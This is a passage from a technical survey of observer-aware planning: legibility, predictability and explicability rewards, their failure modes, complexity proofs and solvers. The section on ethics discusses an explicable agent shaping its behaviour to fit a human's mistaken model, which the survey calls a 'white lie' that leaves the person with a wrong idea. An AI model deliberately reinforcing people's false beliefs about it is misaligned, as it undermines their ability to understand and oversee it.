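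The paper's alternative rewards an action for how much it reduces the KL divergence between the observer's belief and the truth. The paper makes the belief the first argument of the divergence, but the arguments have to be swapped to avoid infinite values. If the agent goes round a loop and the observer's belief returns to where it started, the rewards around the loop sum to zero.

This holds only without discounting. On a loop that takes the belief from 0.50 to 0.88 and back, the agent gains 0.57 and then loses 0.57. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts for only 0.51, so each lap has a net gain of about 0.06. A modest penalty per step would outweigh that gain.

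Lepers and colleagues found that a pure legibility reward can also fail when it is negative. Once the observer strongly believes in the right goal, the penalties become so small that their solver has trouble finding a policy that reaches that goal. They add a further penalty for every step, so that a path that never ends has an infinite total penalty. The same addition would stop a PoLMDP agent from waiting if the penalty per step were more than 1, the highest possible score.

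### Adjusting a policy the agent already has

A PoLMDP agent has to plan again with the new reward. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, skip this step. They take an agent that has already learned a policy for its task, together with a set of alternative policies that an observer might think it is following, and adjust its action values directly:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a).

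Here π is the agent's true policy, and P(π | s, a) is the probability the observer assigns to π after seeing one action, starting from equal priors. The factor α serves as the observer weight. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest adjusted value.

The bonus is normalised, unlike the PoLMDP score, because the observer's action probabilities sum to 1 for each policy, and moving B farther away changes nothing. In the running example, going straight has an adjusted value of −4 − 0.69α and going left has −5 − 0.13α, so the robot goes left if α is above about 1.8. The absurd loop has the same bonus as the left move but an action value of −15, so the robot never chooses it.

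The disadvantage is that the method looks only one action ahead for legibility. Q(s, a) is the value of taking an action and then returning to the task policy, so the agent never makes an ambiguous move to reach a place where it can signal clearly. A PoLMDP agent can do this because its solver adds up future scores. As with Miura and Zilberstein's per-step limit, small losses at each step can also add up.

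It does, however, apply to behaviour that has no goal state. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), a later summary of this research, equates the policy with the agent's intention, and an agent may follow a policy indefinitely. The designer can also give the observer action values that differ from the agent's.

Persiani and Hellström first tried the method on an empty 7 × 7 grid with a possible goal in each of three corners. Under the ordinary policies, the agent walked to a wall next to the goal and followed it, even if the wall also led to another goal. Under the adjusted policies with α = 1, it followed the wall that identified the goal. For one of the goals, the agent walked up the middle of the grid to stay clear of the other two.

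The paper's larger experiment used a neural network to steer an agent through tunnels 200 cells long and 12 wide. The agent received a reward of 1 for each cell of its own colour and lost 10 if it hit an obstacle, which ended the episode. Patches of three other colours gave no reward, and the observer had to infer which of the four colours the agent was seeking. The table gives averages over 200 episodes. The first two rows show shares of the maximum reward that a policy seeking that colour could have collected, and the last shows the average probability that the observer assigned to the true policy.

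| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own colour collected | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Other colours collected | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Tunnels finished without a crash | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Legibility | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

An observer who guessed at random would give the true policy a probability of 0.25, so the unadjusted agent was barely legible. Raising α to 0.5 achieved two thirds of the total improvement, and the agent's share of its own colour fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent loses noticeably only at high values of α. That is fair for the colour it collected but understates the loss of safety, because crashes rose from 1% of tunnels to 5% at the smallest adjustment and to 13% at the largest. In some layouts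 with a high α, the agent avoided the other colour so strongly that it collected none of its own.

The legibility figures come from the same observer model that the adjustment uses, and no people took part. The details of that model are also uncertain. The paper describes both agent and observer as greedy, meaning that the agent always picks the action with the highest value and the observer expects it to. A strictly greedy observer would give the true policy a probability of zero after any other action, so the adjustment could change the agent's behaviour only to break a tie. Since the behaviour did change, the observer must have allowed for some suboptimal actions.

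### Legible behaviour as teaching material

An observer who infers goals could also be a machine. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers the reward function behind examples of behaviour. Faria and colleagues, who also tested their policies on people, compared examples from a PoLMDP policy with examples from the optimal policy.

When the examples were unconnected state-action pairs, the learner identified the right reward about 80% of the time after 5 examples from the legible policy, but needed 7 from the optimal policy to do as well. When the examples formed connected trajectories, the learner's performance did not differ significantly between the two policies.

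Both results fit the way the score works. The PoLMDP rates each state and action in isolation, so its policy should do well when the learner sees nothing else. A trajectory also shows where the agent is heading, which may make up for ambiguous individual moves. Someone watching a robot normally sees a trajectory, so the test shows an advantage in the less realistic case.

The paper also does not specify how the learner normalises its probabilities. A learner that normalised over actions would be a fairly independent check on the score. One that normalised over goals would share the score's bias towards nearby goals, so it might interpret PoLMDP examples more easily than another learner would.

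## Predictability and explicability as rewards

An observer who already knows the robot is heading for A learns nothing about its goal from a left move, but may still want to guess its next step to stay out of its way. Predictability addresses this concern. The observer may also worry if the robot does something that makes no sense to them, which explicability addresses. Researchers have defined both terms in several ways, and the choice of definition changes what the agent does.

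### Two early definitions of predictability

Miura and Zilberstein give two ways to write predictability as an OAMDP, both taken from work on deterministic problems. The first follows Dragan and colleagues in treating higher-value trajectories as more predictable. Maximising predictability then means maximising the task reward, so the planner returns an ordinary optimal policy.

Defining a path's predictability by its value is reasonable when there is a single best path, but it doesn't help when there are many. An agent that has to cross an open room in five moves across and five moves down has 252 shortest paths. They all have the same value, so by this definition they are equally predictable, although an observer would struggle to guess which one the agent will take. The definition also gives the agent no reason to take a slightly longer route through a corridor, where there is only one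 sensible way to go.

The second definition, t-predictability, comes from Fisac and colleagues. The observer watches the first t actions and then guesses all the others. The agent chooses its behaviour to maximise

Pr(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | a₁, …, aₜ).

This favours behaviour with few plausible continuations, but to express it as an OAMDP, Miura and Zilberstein need a separate type for every possible trajectory. With three actions and 20 steps, that is nearly 3.5 billion types. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by considering only a limited number of the lowest-cost plans.

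Whole trajectories are also a poor prediction target when actions have uncertain effects. Suppose each move on a slippery floor works as intended with probability 0.85. An observer who knew every move the robot would attempt would still predict ten successive positions correctly only about 20% of the time.

### Counting wrong guesses

Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, ask the observer for one guess at a time. At each step, the observer guesses either the agent's next action or its next state, sees what happens and guesses again. The observer knows the agent's task and expects the agent to follow a softmax policy π̂ for it. In state s, the observer's belief about the next action is therefore π̂(a | s), and the belief about the next state is

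b(s′) = Σₐ π̂(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

The observer always guesses the likeliest option and picks at random if several tie. Lepers and colleagues write pred for the probability that the guess matches what the agent then does. If k options tie for likeliest, pred is 1/k for each of them and zero for everything else. The agent's reward is

R = pred − 1.

This reward is 0 when the observer is sure to guess right and −1 when the observer is sure to guess wrong. Without discounting, the value of a policy is minus the expected number of wrong guesses, so −V*(s) is the smallest expected number of wrong guesses the agent can achieve from state s.

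The resulting problem is an ordinary MDP. The observer already knows the task, unlike the observer in a legible MDP, so what they expect in a given state does not depend on how the agent got there. The reward therefore depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Ignoring history does no harm here, whereas in the PoLMDP it discards evidence about a goal the observer does not yet know. The planner solves one MDP to work out what the observer expects and a second to choose the agent's behaviour.

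The formulation limits the observer to guessing something that the next transition reveals, so it can't express legibility or explicability, which depend on a hidden type that stays fixed.

When the observer guesses actions, β has no effect on the reward, because any positive β ranks the actions in the same order, so the planner does not need to know how rational the observer thinks the agent is. However, the reward treats all wrong guesses alike. If the observer knows that the robot in the running example wants A, they guess "straight", and the robot loses 1 whether it goes left, goes right or takes the absurd loop.

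An agent rewarded for predictability may still make an unexpected move if that prevents more wrong guesses later. Suppose the straight route to A crosses an open floor where, at each of two later steps, the robot has three equally good moves. The observer guesses wrong two times in three at each of those steps, or 1.33 times in total on average. If the robot goes left, the observer guesses the first move wrong, but the route then enters a corridor where the observer makes no more wrong guesses. The left route's total is one wrong guess, so the robot takes it.

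Lepers and colleagues found this pattern in grid mazes, where their agent sometimes took a longer route through a narrow corridor to avoid a room. When it did enter a room, it walked to the nearer of the two walls leading to the exit and followed it, because only one action is optimal along such a wall. In one maze, the agent could go through a corridor and then a room, or the reverse. It had no preference without discounting, but with discounting it took the corridor first, because early wrong guesses then count for more.

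An agent that makes its states predictable can behave differently from one that makes its actions predictable. In another maze, two corridors led to the goal and took equally long on average, but one had slippery cells that could carry the agent two cells instead of one. The action-predictable agent had no reason to avoid them, because the observer could still guess what it would try to do. The state-predictable agent took the other corridor, even though that required a move the observer did not expect.

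Both rewards concern how well the observer guesses. Lepers and colleagues cite Schadenberg and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of an observer's guesses does not always match how predictable the robot feels to people. A designer of a social robot might care more about how predictable it feels, which neither reward measures.

### Whether a predictable agent finishes

Some legibility rewards gave the agent a reason to wait forever. Proposition 1 of Lepers and colleagues rules this out for action predictability without discounting. It assumes that, in the observer's version of the task, at least one policy is certain to reach the goal, and a policy has a value of minus infinity exactly when it might not reach the goal.

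To prove this, suppose an agent keeps moving among some set of states without ever reaching the goal. An optimal policy for the task must leave that set from some state. In that state, the agent does something else, so the observer guesses wrong at least half the time. The agent returns to that state infinitely often, so the expected number of wrong guesses is infinite. A policy that is certain to reach the goal has a finite expected number, so it is always better. In the running example, a robot that stood still would cause a wrong guess at every step, because the observer would keep expecting it to set off for A.

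The guarantee holds only without discounting. Suppose a robot is at a door. If it goes through, as the observer expects, it must then take six steps at which two moves are equally good, so the observer guesses wrong three times on average. The robot could instead take a slide back to the start of a corridor, ten predictable steps from the same door, which causes one wrong guess per lap. Without discounting, sliding forever adds up to infinitely many wrong guesses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is only 1.46 for sliding forever, against 2.1 for going through the door, so the robot never finishes.

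Proposition 2 says that the guarantee does not extend to state predictability. The counterexample has only two states, a start and a goal, and two actions. The first action always leaves the agent at the start. The second reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Each step has a task reward of −1. (The paper prints +1, but the argument needs a negative reward, because otherwise the best way to do the task would be to wait.)

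An agent that wants to finish has to use the second action, so the observer expects it to. The observer also knows that this action usually fails, and therefore guesses at every step that the agent will still be at the start. If the agent takes the first action forever, the observer is always right and the value is 0. If the agent takes the second action, its value V satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0 + V) + 0.1 × (−1 + 0), so V = −1.

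The observer guesses wrong exactly once, when the agent reaches the goal, so the most state-predictable policy never reaches it. According to the paper's conclusion, both rewards lead to policies that reach the goal, but Proposition 2 contradicts this for state predictability.

Lepers and colleagues suggest penalizing every step, as they do for legibility rewards. Adding the action-predictability reward has the same effect, because the observer in the example expects the second action and would guess wrong whenever the agent took the first. The problem does not arise when actions are deterministic, because an agent that fails to leave a set of states also ends up somewhere the observer did not expect.

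Even an agent that is certain to finish may take a very long time, because the reward depends on wrong guesses but not on the number of steps. The robot in the running example would enter the corridor even if it were a thousand steps long. Lepers and colleagues propose either adding the task reward or minimising wrong guesses under a limit on the loss of task return. If the task reward is added with the original costs, the left route costs one unit more but avoids a third of a wrong guess, so the robot takes it only if the observer weight is above 3.

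### Explicability as distance from an expected plan

For an observer who knows the goal but is mistaken about the agent, Zhang and colleagues choose the plan that minimises

cost(plan) + α × dist(plan, anticipated plan).

The robot's own model determines the cost, the human's model of the robot determines the anticipated plan, and α is the observer weight. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* uses this same linear combination and defines an explicable planning problem by the two models and the distance function. If the human's model is unavailable, the planner can instead use a learned model of how people label the steps of a plan.

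Choosing the distance is the hard part. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers agree on neither the distance function nor the set of plans the human expects. One reasonable choice is a plan's extra cost over the best plan in the human's model. For an observer who knows the goal is A, going left in the running example is then at distance 1 and going right is at distance 3.

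Miura and Zilberstein remark that plan distances do not carry over well to an OAMDP. An OAMDP agent collects its reward step by step, and when actions have uncertain effects, the same policy can produce many different sequences. For such problems, Gong and Zhang compared distributions over trajectories instead, as Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, recount. Their measure is the KL divergence. With p as the distribution that the agent produces and q as the one that the observer expects, it splits into two parts:

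D(p‖q) = −H(p) − E_p[ log q ].

H(p) is the entropy of the agent's behaviour, which rises as the behaviour becomes more varied. An agent that minimises the divergence is therefore rewarded both for doing what the observer expects and for variety. If the divergence is computed for the first move alone, a robot that copies the softmax policy and goes left 26% of the time gets a perfect score of zero. An observer who always guessed "straight" would be wrong 29% of the time, so the robot is not especially predictable even though it is perfectly explicable.

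Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) drop the entropy terms, which favours narrower behaviour. In the one-move case, only the expected value of log q remains, and the robot maximises it by always going straight. This also makes the robot more predictable, although its behaviour no longer matches the distribution the observer expects.

### Explicability as not looking random

The version of explicability that fits an OAMDP most easily adds one more type, θ₀, for an agent that acts at random. If the observer can explain the agent's behaviour by some goal, they will put little belief in θ₀. Miura and Zilberstein therefore set the reward to

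R_b(b) = −b(θ₀).

In the running example, a random robot makes each of the three moves with probability 1/3. Suppose the observer starts by giving A, B and the random type equal probability. After a left move, the belief in the random type is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.26 + 0.035), or 0.53. The table gives the beliefs after each move.

| First move | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in a random robot |
|---|---|---|---|
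| Straight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Left | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Right | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Going straight is the most explicable move, although it leaves the observer unable to tell whether the robot is heading for A or B. Going right is as explicable as going left, even for a robot heading for A, because the reward does not depend on whether the explanation is true.

The table also shows that including the random type makes a left move less legible. Without that type, going left raised the belief in A to 0.88. With it, going left raises the belief hardly more than going straight does. A left move still makes A much more likely than B, but it shifts even more belief from A and B to the random type.

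In this example, the prior that a designer chooses for the random type determines whether legible behaviour is worthwhile at all. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that people start with less belief in this type than in the others. If it has a prior of 0.1 and the goals share the rest equally, a left move raises the belief in A to 0.70 and the belief in a random robot to 0.20. After a straight move, these beliefs are 0.48 and 0.05.

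The observer's inference from the absurd loop is much less sensitive to the prior. The loop's cost is 15 for A and 17 for B, so a softmax robot with either goal would almost never take it, while a random robot choosing among four moves would take it a quarter of the time. Even if the observer gives the random type a prior probability of 0.001, seeing the loop raises it to 0.97. The extra type thus fixes the earlier observer model, in which the loop was as legible as a left move.

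The timing of a detour matters because the evidence accumulates. If the priors are again equal and the robot first makes three moves as ordinary as going straight, the belief that it is random falls to 0.05, and a left move then raises it only to 0.11 instead of 0.53. An explicable robot would therefore prefer to behave normally for a while before doing anything odd, whereas a legible robot would prefer to reveal its goal immediately.

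### One observer for all three properties

Sreedharan and colleagues use the random type to put legibility, predictability and explicability in a single framework. The observer considers several models of the agent, one of which, M⁰, stands for "none of the models I had in mind". It assigns the same small probability to every possible behaviour. The observer updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the agent minimises one of three costs, where hᵢ is its behaviour up to step i:

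- for explicability, Σ αᵢ P(M⁰ | hᵢ);
- for legibility, Σ αᵢ (1 − P(true goal | hᵢ));
- for predictability, Σ αᵢ (1 − P(rest of the behaviour | hᵢ)).

The weights αᵢ determine how much each step matters. Earlier definitions follow from particular choices of weights and models. Legibility, as defined in the work on robot arms, gives M⁰ a prior of zero and puts more weight on early steps. The t-predictability of Fisac and colleagues puts all the weight on step t and assumes that the observer knows the agent's true model. A t-predictable agent may begin very strangely because the steps before t have no weight.

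For the older kind of explicability, the observer has one model besides M⁰ and judges only the complete plan. If the observer expects a softmax agent, the plan's likelihood is proportional to exp(−β × extra cost), so ranking plans by the probability of M⁰ or by extra cost gives the same order. A planner that trades explicability against task return could still choose differently under the two measures, because the probability levels off near 0 and 1 while the extra cost does not. If the observer expects only optimal plans, the measure becomes a yes-or-no test.

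Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of an office robot that can move down, left or right but cannot revisit a cell. The robot is delivering coffee, and the floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. One path is optimal for both deliveries, which makes it explicable but not legible. A second is optimal only for coffee, which makes it both explicable and legible. A third is equally bad for both deliveries, but it can continue in only one way, so the manager can predict the rest of it. The fourth is a long detour that makes delivering mail impossible. Under earlier definitions, this path would be the most legible, but in the new framework it mostly persuades the manager that something is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude more generally that "inexplicable plans are also illegible."

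Unlike with plan distances, how explicable a move is in this framework also depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose the robot in the running example gains a second route that is as good as going straight for both goals. Going left still costs one unit more, but with equal priors, the belief that the robot is random after a left move is now 0.59 instead of 0.53. Sreedharan and colleagues think this is right because the agent has passed up more good options.

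In the same calculation, the belief that the robot is random after a straight move also rises, from 0.19 to 0.23, because a robot with a goal now divides its choices between two equally good routes. Under Chakraborti and colleagues' definitions, a second route should make the robot harder to predict but no less explicable, so the Bayesian explicability score also partly reflects predictability.

The observer's expectations may also change as they watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) models a human who revises their expectations after each action, and maximises a weighted sum of explicability and plan cost. Its Bayesian comparison of plans does not work when the human and the robot use different kinds of model, a serious restriction for a method meant for people who misunderstand the robot.

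That misunderstanding makes explicability ethically awkward. If the observer's models were right, the agent could usually be explicable just by doing its task well. An agent that changes its behaviour to fit a wrong model reinforces the mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues say this could be called a white lie. They also describe a milder version, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the human expects. This loses no task return but still leaves the human with the wrong idea.

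### A limit on what explicability may cost

Doing what a person expects can also be dangerous if the person's model is wrong. Hanni and colleagues describe a robot arm that hands a box to a person by putting it down in one of two places, the nearer of which is next to a cup. If the cup is empty, the robot should use the nearer place, as the person expects. If the cup is full, the robot might spill water there and cause an electric shock, but the person may not be able to see whether the cup is full. A planner that minimises a weighted sum of cost and distance from the expected behaviour could choose either place, depending on the weight.

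Their alternative is to maximise explicability subject to a limit. They assume that the planner has both the agent's own model and the human's model of the agent, and they measure explicability by the policy's return in the human's model. The agent solves

maximise V^π in the human's model, subject to V^π(s) ≥ δ V*(s) in the agent's model for every state s,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. The condition applies in every state, so it also holds from any point during execution.

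Suppose the running example has an added reward of 10 for reaching A, so that going straight has a return of 6 and going left has a return of 5. The human wrongly thinks that the straight route is blocked and expects a return of only 2 from it. With δ = 0.8, the robot needs a return of at least 4.8 in its own model, so it goes left, as the human expects. If the robot knows that the left route is wet and has a return of only 3, it has to go straight and surprise the human.

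A fractional limit only makes sense if returns are positive. With the original costs, the best return is −4 and 0.8 times that is −3.2, which no policy can achieve. The limit also depends on the size of the positive reward. If reaching A is worth 100, the best return is 96 and the limit is 76.8, which allows even the absurd loop, with its return of 85. Hanni and colleagues (2025) use an absolute limit instead, which avoids both problems.

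A limit on expected return also does little to rule out rare accidents. A 1% chance of an accident with a penalty of 10 lowers the left route's expected return only from 5 to 4.9, still above 4.8. The 2024 paper assumes that unsafe behaviour has a low return, so the designer has to make the penalty for accidents large enough for that to be true. The 2025 method adds separate safety costs.

The optimisation is difficult because there are two models, the agent's and the human's. The usual linear program for a constrained MDP optimises over how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the human is wrong about the effects of actions, the same policy has different frequencies in the two models, and the program no longer applies.

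Hanni and colleagues first remove every action whose Q* in the agent's model is below δ V*(s). A policy that used such an action would violate the limit even if it acted optimally afterwards, so this step never removes an acceptable policy. The planner still checks the whole policy, so small losses cannot add up undetected as they can under Miura and Zilberstein's per-step limit.

The search starts from the agent's optimal policy and replaces one action at a time with an action that is no better for the task. It abandons a branch once the policy violates the limit. The remaining policies may do well in different states, and Hanni and colleagues prove that the search finds every policy that no other acceptable policy beats in the human's model. The number of candidates can be very large, so they also offer a greedy search that returns one such policy and an approximation that groups similar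 states.

### Conflicts between the properties

In the running example, a single move brings all three properties into conflict. The beliefs that the robot is random assume equal priors on A, B and the random type.

| | Straight | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Task return | −4 | −5 |
| Belief in A, if the observer considers only A and B | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Belief in a random robot | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the move, to an observer who knows the goal is A | 0.71 | 0.26 |

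Going left improves legibility at the expense of every other objective. They conflict because the best move for A is also the best move for B. If the best way to A had been a poor way to B, as with the office robot's second path, the robot could have been efficient, legible and explicable at once.

A designer who wants both legibility and explicability can combine the rewards. Suppose the random type has a prior of 0.1 and the robot's reward is the belief in A minus c times the belief that the robot is random. Ignoring task cost, going left gains 0.23 in legibility and loses 0.15 in explicability, so it gives the higher reward when c is below about 1.5.

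In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, combining the two rewards shortened the agent's detour but did not remove it, because the agent can choose how far to go out of its way. An agent rewarded only for explicability heads for its goal, and the task-optimal policy was also optimal for explicability.

The penalty on b(θ₀) may not be the only cause of the smaller detour, because adding the random type by itself changes the legibility reward. With equal priors and the Euclidean distance that Miura and Zilberstein used, the legibility reward in the running example is −0.74 for going straight and −0.79 for going left. The robot would therefore go straight even if moving left had no action cost and there were no reward for explicability. A planner can thus discourage strange signals by modeling an observer who might attribute them to the random type.

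Legibility and predictability conflict less when the observer does not know the goal, because working out the goal helps the observer predict later moves. Suppose there are eight possible goals and the robot has to pass three forks, each of which halves the number of goals it could be heading for. The observer would guess wrong half the time at each fork, for an average of 1.5 wrong guesses in total. If the robot could instead reveal its goal with one unexpected move at the start, the observer would make only one wrong guess. Lepers and colleagues' formulation cannot represent this benefit because its observer knows the task from the beginning.

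Predictability and explicability can also conflict. The robot that goes left to reach a corridor reduces the total number of wrong guesses, but its first move makes an observer with equal priors think it more likely that the robot is acting at random. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate such behaviour better if they know that the agent is trying to communicate. A planner that relied on this would need to model the observer's beliefs about the agent's model of the observer, and reasoning about such nested beliefs is much harder.

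## Solving the problems with full and partial observation

Planning for an observer can be hard even without nested beliefs. A planner can solve an ordinary MDP, and therefore a PoLMDP, in polynomial time. But Miura and Zilberstein prove that an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer belongs to a much harder class of problems, so planners have to approximate the solution for all but small OAMDPs.

### How hard an OAMDP is

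Miura and Zilberstein show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an OAMDP has a policy with a value of at least a given threshold K over a given planning horizon. The policy may depend on the whole history. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally believe that they take more than polynomial time to solve.

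It is fairly simple to show that the question is in PSPACE. The possible outcomes of a policy form a tree as deep as the planning horizon, and a computer can work through it one branch at a time without storing the whole tree. This assumes that the horizon is polynomial in the size of the input and that computing the reward takes at most polynomial memory.

Miura and Zilberstein show that the question is as hard as anything in PSPACE by turning QSAT, a PSPACE-complete problem, into an OAMDP. QSAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true when some of its variables carry "there exists" and others "for all". In the OAMDP, the variables receive truth values one after another. The agent chooses the value of each "there exists" variable, while each "for all" variable is assigned true or false at random with equal probability.

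The agent's state shows only the latest value, so the construction uses the observer's beliefs to store the earlier ones. Each variable has its own type, and the observer starts with equal belief in every type. When a variable becomes false, the agent enters a state that the observer thinks an agent of the matching type could never reach. The belief in that type falls to zero and stays there, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Once every variable has a value, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the recorded values make the formula true and 0 otherwise.

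For example, in the statement "there exists an x such that, for all y, x or y is true", the agent gets the reward if it makes x true, however the coin sets y, so the value is 1. If it makes x false, the value is 0.5. In general, the agent can achieve a value of 1 exactly when the QSAT formula is true, so an algorithm that solved every OAMDP would also solve QSAT.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the reward in its proof is very different from legibility. That reward is a logical formula that checks which beliefs are exactly zero. A softmax observer who assumes that all types have the same transition dynamics never rules out any type, so its beliefs could not encode truth values in this way. The proof therefore leaves open whether maximising an ordinary legibility reward is equally hard.

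Miura and Zilberstein show that the general problem is still NP-hard when the agent is restricted to stationary policies, which ignore the history, even if every action has only one possible outcome. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

The proof uses 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause, where each clause has three variables. The agent goes through the clauses and picks a value each time a variable appears. It could make a variable true in one clause and false in another, but the observer's beliefs record every choice, and the agent gets the reward only if its choices are consistent. The agent passes through each state at most once, so remembering the history would not help it. The difficulty comes from the reward's dependence on the belief, which the PoLMDP removes.

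Finite-horizon POMDPs are also PSPACE-complete, so in theory an OAMDP reduces to a POMDP in polynomial time. However, the known reduction goes through QSAT, and Miura and Zilberstein expect no practical benefit from it. They also note that interactive POMDPs are harder still, and that researchers consider their complexity doubly exponential in the input size.

### Why standard solvers do not carry over

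Adding the belief to the state removes the dependence on history, but value iteration cannot loop over the infinitely many states that result.

POMDP solvers also have to deal with continuous beliefs. Many of them store their linear functions as a finite set of vectors, known as α-vectors, so that the value of a belief b is

V(b) = max α · b, with the maximum over all vectors α in the set.

Each α-vector covers the whole range of beliefs, so work done at one belief improves the estimates at others. But α-vectors are linear, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex, which means that its value halfway between two beliefs cannot exceed the average of its values at those beliefs. The logarithmic legibility reward violates this condition, so no set of α-vectors can represent it. The reward is −4.61 when the belief in the true goal is 0.01 and −0.01 when the belief is 0.99, an average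 of −2.31, but it is −0.69 at the midpoint of 0.50.

Lepers and colleagues point out that the value of an OAMDP can change abruptly between two nearly identical beliefs. Suppose the observer thinks that only a robot bound for A could open a certain door. If the observer gives A a probability of one in a million, opening the door raises it to 1. But if that probability is exactly zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the planner needs some other convention, such as leaving the belief at zero. A solver that estimated the value at one of these beliefs from the value at the other could be badly wrong.

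### Searching forward from the start

Miura and Zilberstein used AO* and UCT, two algorithms that search forward from the initial state and need neither a Markov reward nor α-vectors. Both search a graph in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events.

AO* repeatedly extends the partial plan that currently looks best and passes the new values back to the start. It returns an optimal policy if it has an optimistic estimate of the value of the unexplored parts of the graph. A good estimate lets it skip large parts of the graph, but good estimates are hard to find when rewards depend on beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein ran AO* without such an estimate.

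UCT runs many simulated episodes. In state s at depth d, it picks the action a with the highest

Q(s, a, d) + C √( 2 log N(s, d) / N(s, a, d) ).

Here Q is the estimated value of the action, N(s, d) counts visits to the state at that depth, and N(s, a, d) counts how often the simulated agent then took action a. The second term favours actions that UCT has seldom tried, and C sets how strongly. To estimate the value of a new node, Miura and Zilberstein simulated the task-optimal policy from that node ten times. UCT eventually finds the best policy, but its policy after a fixed number of simulations comes with no guarantee.

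The tests used the maze, blocks and crosswalk problems, including a new version of the crosswalk problem in which the observer does not know whether the crosswalk is near the pedestrian or so far away that the car does not need to slow down. Accelerating early is the most legible way to show that the crosswalk is far away, because a car that would soon have to stop gains little by speeding up.

With limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO* failed on two problems: the maze with a pure legibility reward, and the crosswalk problem in which the car shows that it has noticed the pedestrian. Neither is large for an ordinary MDP. The crosswalk problem has 31 car positions, 5 speeds and 11 pedestrian positions, or 1,705 combinations. But AO* has to search histories, and in the maze, nine actions with up to three outcomes each can produce more than 14 million histories in five steps.

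AO* did better in the blocks problems, where it could skip much of the graph. UCT, with up to 100,000 simulations, improved on the task-optimal policy wherever improvement was possible. Longer horizons usually made the problems harder, except where the agent could convince the observer in the first few steps. The reported times exclude the time needed to compute Q* for every type, which the observer model requires.

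Miura and Zilberstein present these as initial results on feasibility. Where AO* failed, there is no optimal value to compare with, so the experiments do not show how far UCT's policies are from optimal.

### Putting a grid over the beliefs

Miura and colleagues later proposed two algorithms with theoretical guarantees, Grid-VI and Grid-RTDP. Grid-VI applies value iteration to a regular grid of observer beliefs. POMDP planners have long used grid methods. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that these methods choose a finite set of beliefs, run value iteration on them and interpolate the values of the rest.

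Interpolation matters when evidence is weak. Suppose the grid points for the belief in A are 0.1 apart, and each step of a detour shifts the belief by about 0.04. Starting from 0.50, a planner that rounded to the nearest grid point would return from 0.54 to 0.50 after every step, so the evidence would never add up. Interpolation preserves the effect of the step by computing the value at 0.54 as 60% of the value at 0.50 plus 40% of the value at 0.60. This works well only if the value changes smoothly between grid points, so the jumps described above are a problem here too.

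The number of grid points also rises steeply with the number of types. With a spacing of 0.1, there are 11 points for two types, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. In a maze with 625 cells and ten possible goals, the planner would have to store nearly 58 million values.

Grid-RTDP uses the same grid but concentrates on promising states, which it identifies with heuristic estimates. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) simulates runs from the start and updates the states it meets. *Solving POMDPs* (Bonet and Geffner, 2009) describes RTDP-Bel, a related algorithm for POMDPs that stores its values in a table of discretised beliefs. This kind of POMDP method can carry over to OAMDPs because it does not use α-vectors.

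In experiments by Miura and colleagues, Grid-RTDP had good anytime performance, meaning it was useful even if stopped early. They describe this performance as comparable to that of the existing approach, which has no guarantees. The main advantage of Grid-RTDP is therefore its guarantee.

### A speed test against the PoLMDP

Faria and colleagues compared the legible MDP with the PoLMDP in mazes where a robot could move in four directions or wait. Each move had a 15% chance of leaving the robot where it was. One test kept the maze at 25 × 25 cells and varied the number of possible goals from 3 to 10. The other varied the maze's size from 40 to 5,625 states, with six goals in every maze except the smallest, which had room for only three.

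Each method had two hours to solve each of 250 sampled pairs of a starting position and a goal per maze. The PoLMDP never failed. The legible MDP failed on 40 to 60% of pairs in most mazes and on 4 to 13% in mazes with 100 states or fewer. The PoLMDP's average time also grew much more slowly as the mazes got larger.

These failures left far fewer results for the legible MDP than for the PoLMDP. To balance the samples, Faria and colleagues cut each maze's sample to 100 pairs, the largest number available in every condition. They first dropped the pairs that had taken longest, then sampled at random where more than 100 remained. They argue that this reduced bias, because the two-hour limit had also selected pairs by time.

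It applies the same selection twice. The legible MDP could solve all the remaining pairs, which are probably easier than average, so its average times look better than they would on the full set. This bias works against the PoLMDP, which makes the PoLMDP's speed advantage more convincing. But the legibility comparison now leaves out the harder pairs, on which the two methods might have behaved very differently.

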